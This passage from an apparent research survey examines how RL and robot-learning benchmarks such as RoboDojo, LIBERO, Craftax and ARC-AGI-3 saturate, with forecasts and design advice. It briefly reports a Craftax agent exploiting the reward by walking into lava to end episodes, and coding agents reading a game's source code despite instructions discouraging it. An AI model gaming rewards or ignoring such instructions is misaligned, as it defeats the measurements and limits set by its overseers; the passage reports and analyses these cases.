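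| RoboTwin 2.0, randomised | June 2025 | 1,932 | 2,137 | 96% | 16 |
| RoboDojo | July 2026 | 2,250 | 2,195 | 44% | Not yet |

The older benchmarks took between 7 and 21 months to saturate, except for the plain version of RoboTwin 2.0, which an existing policy had already saturated at release. LIBERO's figure is an upper limit because the first policy in the data to be tested on it appeared a year after its release.

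The criterion is better as an early warning than as proof that a benchmark is useless. On the randomised RoboTwin 2.0, the best policy still averaged only 76%. The formula can show how much separating power remains. Suppose one policy is 100 points stronger than another, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Using the earlier formula for the number of seeds, the number of pass-or-fail trials each policy needs is:

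| Task difficulty, relative to the weaker policy | Weaker policy | Stronger policy | Trials per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 points harder | 9% | 15% | 460 |
| Equal | 50% | 64% | 190 |
| 200 points easier | 76% | 85% | 310 |
| 400 points easier | 91% | 95% | 740 |
| 800 points easier | 99.0% | 99.4% | 6,500 |

The median task in the randomised RoboTwin 2.0 is about 200 points below the best policy, so comparing two leading policies there takes less than twice as many trials as on ideal tasks. LIBERO's median task is 800 points below its best policy, so the same comparison takes over 30 times as many trials as on ideal tasks. Both benchmarks count as saturated, but only LIBERO has become impractical for ranking the leading policies.

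A stricter threshold also gives a different saturation date. LIBERO took 21 months before the best policy had an expected score of 90% on 90% of the tasks. A designer should therefore choose the threshold before release and publish it.

Designers without a statistical model can instead check how many trials they can discard before the policy ranking changes. On RoboDojo and RoboTwin 2.0, rankings from 1% of the data had a correlation of 0.95 with the full rankings. SimplerEnv needed 20% of its data to reach that correlation, and LIBERO needed 50%. LIBERO had fewer trials per policy to begin with, but most of its trials were also successes, which barely separated the policies.

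A sudden rise in scores can also come from a change in the software. When Yang and colleagues moved LIBERO to a newer version of its physics simulator, the starting scene of one task changed, and the same policy succeeded in 37 of 50 attempts instead of 11. The designer should rescore an old agent after every update before concluding that new agents have improved.

### Forecasting when a benchmark will saturate

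The same numbers give a rough estimate of how long a benchmark will last:

years left = (difficulty at the 90th percentile − best level) / points gained per year

Yang and colleagues based their main forecast on the best policy's general capability, which was 2,078 in late October 2026. The record had risen by 727 points a year since June. At that rate, RoboDojo had (2,758 − 2,078) / 727 = 0.94 years left, until September 2027 (95% interval April 2027 to January 2028).

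The estimate depends heavily on the assumed rate of progress. Levels measured on RoboDojo rose by 877 points a year, which gives a date of June 2027. The record for general capability rose by only 69 points a year between December 2022 and June 2026, and at that rate RoboDojo would last almost ten years. The faster rate is based on eight records set in four months, so the June 2027 forecast assumes that this short burst of progress will continue for another year.

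One result suggests that RoboDojo may saturate sooner than forecast. Anthropic reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65% on it, against 42% for WALL-OSS-1.0-lite. That score probably puts the model above the difficulty of the median task, a level the forecast expected the best policy to reach in January 2027. Yang and colleagues could not add the model to the scale because Anthropic had not published its per-task results. Benchmark organisers can avoid this problem by requiring per-task results with every leaderboard entry.

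### Atari, Craftax and ARC-AGI-3

Agent57 passed the human reference on all 57 Atari games in 2020, but it needed about 78 billion frames to do so in the last game, Skiing, far beyond the standard budget of 200 million. By 2023, BBF had reached superhuman performance on Atari 100k, which allows only two hours of play per game. Castro describes a general sense that the Arcade Learning Environment, the Atari benchmark, is saturated because gains on it are hard to achieve, which encourages researchers to move to benchmarks where gains come more easily.

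Whether Atari looks saturated depends on the reference score, however. When Toromanoff and colleagues compared Rainbow's published results with the human world record, the median was only 4.20%. Switching to a higher reference requires no new training runs and shows that agents well above the "human" score may still have much to learn.

Craftax-Classic was close to saturation before its release. Its developers, Matthews and colleagues, had already reached 90% of the maximum reward in 51 minutes. They explain that publishing only this version would have been of little use because other researchers would soon have solved it.

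The full Craftax remained unsaturated for much longer. Al Omari and colleagues reported in late 2025 that the best agent averaged 18% of the maximum reward, or about 41 of 226 points. In November 2026, a program written by coding agents averaged 167 points, or 74%.

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test made of interactive environments, rose even faster. When the ARC Prize Foundation released it in March 2026, people could solve all the environments and leading AI models scored under 1% (ARC Prize Foundation, *ARC-AGI-3*). In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models, in results verified by ARC Prize (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup (Mowshowitz, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, 2026). The standard setup can therefore still separate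 the two models, even though GPT-6.2 Astra has reached the maximum score on the adapted one. The 50%-on-90% criterion can't be applied to these averages because it requires a score for each environment.

### Averages that hide unsolved tasks

Craftax-Classic has 22 achievements, worth 1 point each. An agent that always completes 20 of them and never completes the other two earns 91% of the maximum, so an agent can score above 90% with two tasks entirely unsolved. Matthews and colleagues acknowledge that their agent collected diamonds only somewhat reliably and very rarely ate a plant, which has to ripen first.

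Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026), in *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, trained PPO without a memory on Craftax-Classic for up to 100 billion steps. Their success rates give the following averages:

| Training steps | Average over 22 achievements | Collect a diamond | Eat a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 79% | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| 1 billion | 87% | 14.9% | 3.3% |
| 10 billion | 92% | 30.5% | 20.3% |
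| 100 billion | 94% | 41.7% | 52.8% |

Between 1 billion and 100 billion steps, the success rate for diamonds nearly triples and the rate for plants rises sixteenfold, but the average rises by only 7 points, which makes the benchmark look nearly saturated. The exact figures are uncertain because they come from a single training seed, and the last row seems to be based on about 36 episodes. In a separate test of 10,000 episodes, the agent from 10 billion steps collected a diamond in 35.0% of them.

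Part of the remaining gap came from the reward. An agent loses 0.1 points for each unit of health lost, but walking into lava ends the episode without a penalty. Late in an episode, when few achievements remained and its food or water was running low, the agent could avoid further losses by ending the game. Of the 10,000 test episodes, 69% ended in lava. When Naderi and colleagues added a penalty of 2 points for dying, a new agent no longer walked into lava to end the game, and it did much better on diamonds and plants. A researcher looking only at the average could have mistaken a fault in the reward for the limit of the algorithm.

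Agents with the same average score may also have very different weaknesses. On RoboDojo, the three language models scored 12 points higher on open-ended tasks than the Elo scale predicted and 9 points lower on long tasks. For the other policies, the differences from the predicted scores were below 1 point. Three language models are too few for a firm conclusion.

To catch such cases, a designer can report, alongside the average, the success rate on the hardest tenth of the tasks, the number of tasks no agent has completed, and the number every recent agent completes.

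### Programs written by coding agents

The program that scored 74% on Craftax has no neural network. In *Continuation-Guided LLM Evolution of Program Policies and Goal Compilers in Craftax*, Gallego (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra write the program in C and revise it repeatedly. It then played without calling a language model. He tested each saved version on the same 2,048 new worlds.

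For the first ten rounds, the coding agents saw only the results of whole episodes. The average return stalled at about 84 points, and the program reached the last of the nine floors in 0.29% of games. The agents were then asked to improve each floor's pass rate, and later to restart games from saved states to see whether a change helped the program reach the last floor.

| Version | Average return | Games that reach the last floor | Games that beat the final boss |
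|---|---|---|---|
| After whole-episode feedback | 84.5 | 0.29% | 0.05% |
| After feedback on each floor | 134.2 | 10.45% | 0.88% |
| After restarts from saved states | 144.7 | 15.09% | 1.81% |
| Final version | 167.0 | 50.49% | 8.94% |

A later version, which the agents refined only for the final fight, beat the boss in 28.37% of games.

During development, the agents could read the simulator's source code and restore any saved state. They therefore knew the rules exactly, whereas PPO has to learn them by playing. The finished program received only the observations that any player of the symbolic version gets.

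The program's score provides very little evidence about learning algorithms. Patterson and colleagues distinguish demonstrations, which show what is possible, from scientific studies, which test an explanation. Gallego's program is a demonstration because it is one agent from one line of development, which a person steered by choosing each new kind of feedback.

The training budgets aren't comparable either. Gallego reports that the agents wrote 11.8 million tokens to reach the final version, but gives no total for simulation steps. To collect saved states for one round, the program played 16,384 games. If those games lasted about 48,000 steps each, as games with a later version did, collecting the states took nearly 800 million steps. Development as a whole probably used more than the 1 billion steps that Craftax's longer protocol allows.

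The result is still useful to Craftax's designers because it shows that the public observations contain enough information to earn at least 74% of the reward, so missing information doesn't explain why learning algorithms are stuck near 18%. Craftax is therefore much closer to saturation as a measure of finished agents than as a comparison of algorithms that learn from scratch.

Coding agents do learn something from the environment, beyond recalling what they have read about a game. *Compiled Agency* (Huang and Xiao, 2026) tested this with an unpublished dungeon game. Each agent received a description, an interface and an empty file, and had one session to develop a program, which was then scored on unseen levels. Agents that wrote the program in one attempt, without playing, averaged at most 27%. Access to the game added 10 to 78 points, depending on the model, and GPT-6 Astra's programs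 averaged 97.9% over six sessions. In 30 of 292 runs, agents read the game's source code despite instructions discouraging it, but those runs had no statistical advantage.

A coding agent can therefore count as a learning method, as long as researchers repeat its development sessions as they would repeat seeds. A single session could be misleading, since in the same paper GPT-6 Astra's programs from three sessions won 16, 5 and 12 of 16 games on StarCraft II's hardest difficulty. Garnier and colleagues' flow-control study is a fairer comparison with reinforcement learning than the Craftax one, because its coding agents had the same number of simulation steps as the learning algorithms and used only the public interface.

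A benchmark can accept both kinds of entry but should list them separately. For written programs, the organisers should ask whether the developer read the source code or restored saved states, and how many simulation steps, tokens and independent sessions development took.

### Choosing a response

Designers have responded to saturation in several ways, with different results:

| Response | Example | What happened |
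|---|---|---|
| Smaller training budget | Atari, from 200 million frames to 400,000 | Agents became superhuman after about four years |
| Harder version | Craftax-Classic to Craftax | The best agent was at 18% more than a year later |
| Altered tasks | RoboTwin 2.0 with randomised scenes | Lasted 16 months; the plain version was saturated at release |
| Wider spread of difficulty | RoboDojo | Expected to last about 14 months |

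Cutting the training budget takes the least work, because the tasks stay the same and each run gets shorter. It helps only when algorithms start from scratch, because a limit on steps does little to constrain a language model that already knows the game. If the budget is too small, every algorithm scores near the minimum, as happened on Craftax-1M.

A harder version of a benchmark may test something different from the original. When Al Omari and colleagues put several agents into Craftax, all their groups earned less than 15% of the maximum, and larger groups did worse. This gap was smaller when each agent received its own reward instead of a shared one, so some of the extra difficulty came from working out which agent had earned the points, a problem a single agent never faces.

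**Altered tasks.** Changing the surroundings of an existing task reliably makes it harder. In all 69 pairs of tasks that Yang and colleagues could compare, the version with randomised scenes was harder. The median increase was 424 points on RoboTwin 2.0, enough to lower an expected score from 50% to 8%, but only 77 points on SimplerEnv. Randomised scenes also changed the ranking. Compared with a group of reference policies, one policy lost 421 fewer points when the scenes changed and another lost 612 more. The altered version therefore measured both basic skill and how well a policy handles change, so the designer should report scores on the original and altered versions separately.

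**Wider spread of difficulty.** To last a year, a benchmark needs tasks that are a year's progress beyond the best agent. If progress continues at 727 points a year, Yang and colleagues calculate that a benchmark released in September 2027 would need tasks from about 2,758 to 3,480 points. They project that a benchmark following the present design trend would arrive in July 2027 with tasks from 2,240 to 3,070 points, and that the best policy would saturate it in about eight months.

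Open-ended tasks are a good way to make a robot benchmark difficult. The median score on RoboDojo's open-ended tasks is 2,782 points, and the best policy scores below seven of the eight. But even tasks that defeat every current agent may not stay difficult. Claude Fable 5's programs won no games at StarCraft II's hardest difficulty, while GPT-6 Astra's won 33 of 48.

When tasks span a wide range of difficulty, those far above or below an agent's level do little to separate it from similar agents. To waste fewer trials, the designer can use a short run over the whole range to estimate a new agent's level, then run most of the trials on tasks near that level. Because agents are then tested on different mixes of tasks, their average scores are hard to compare, and the results need a scale like Yang and colleagues'.

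Researchers should stop using a benchmark to rank agents when its scores no longer predict results elsewhere. OpenVLA-OFT, a policy fine-tuned for LIBERO, succeeds in 97% of LIBERO trials but ranks 38th of 44 policies in general capability. LIBERO can still be useful as a quick test that a new policy and its software work at all. The organisers should close the leaderboard but keep the code available so that researchers can repeat old results.

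**Keeping the benchmark for research.** Castro argues against abandoning saturated benchmarks. He accepts that the ALE might have outlived its usefulness if the goal were only to play Atari well, but he sees its purpose as learning how algorithms work. Researchers and reviewers already know the games, and existing extensions can hide parts of the screen, give agents continuous joystick control or add more players. He recommends studying results game by game, asking which games improved, whether they have something in common and whether the gains survive a change of hyperparameters.

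This argument is strongest for learning algorithms, because you can't tell from a high score why an algorithm succeeds. It is weaker for finished agents, where the score is usually what matters. It also holds only if the lessons carry over to other problems. Castro notes that language models rest on decades of research done without them in mind, in answer to the objection that they have made video games irrelevant. That is a reason to continue basic research, but it is not evidence that Atari is the best place to do it.

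Naderi and colleagues' work on Craftax-Classic is a better example of what researchers can still learn from a nearly saturated benchmark. By examining how episodes ended, they found that an agent was ending its own games early, and that a small change to the reward stopped it. Raising the average score by another percentage point would have been much less interesting. They could train an agent for 10 billion steps only because the environment was so fast, and they could recognise the behaviour as a fault because the game's rules were simple and well understood.
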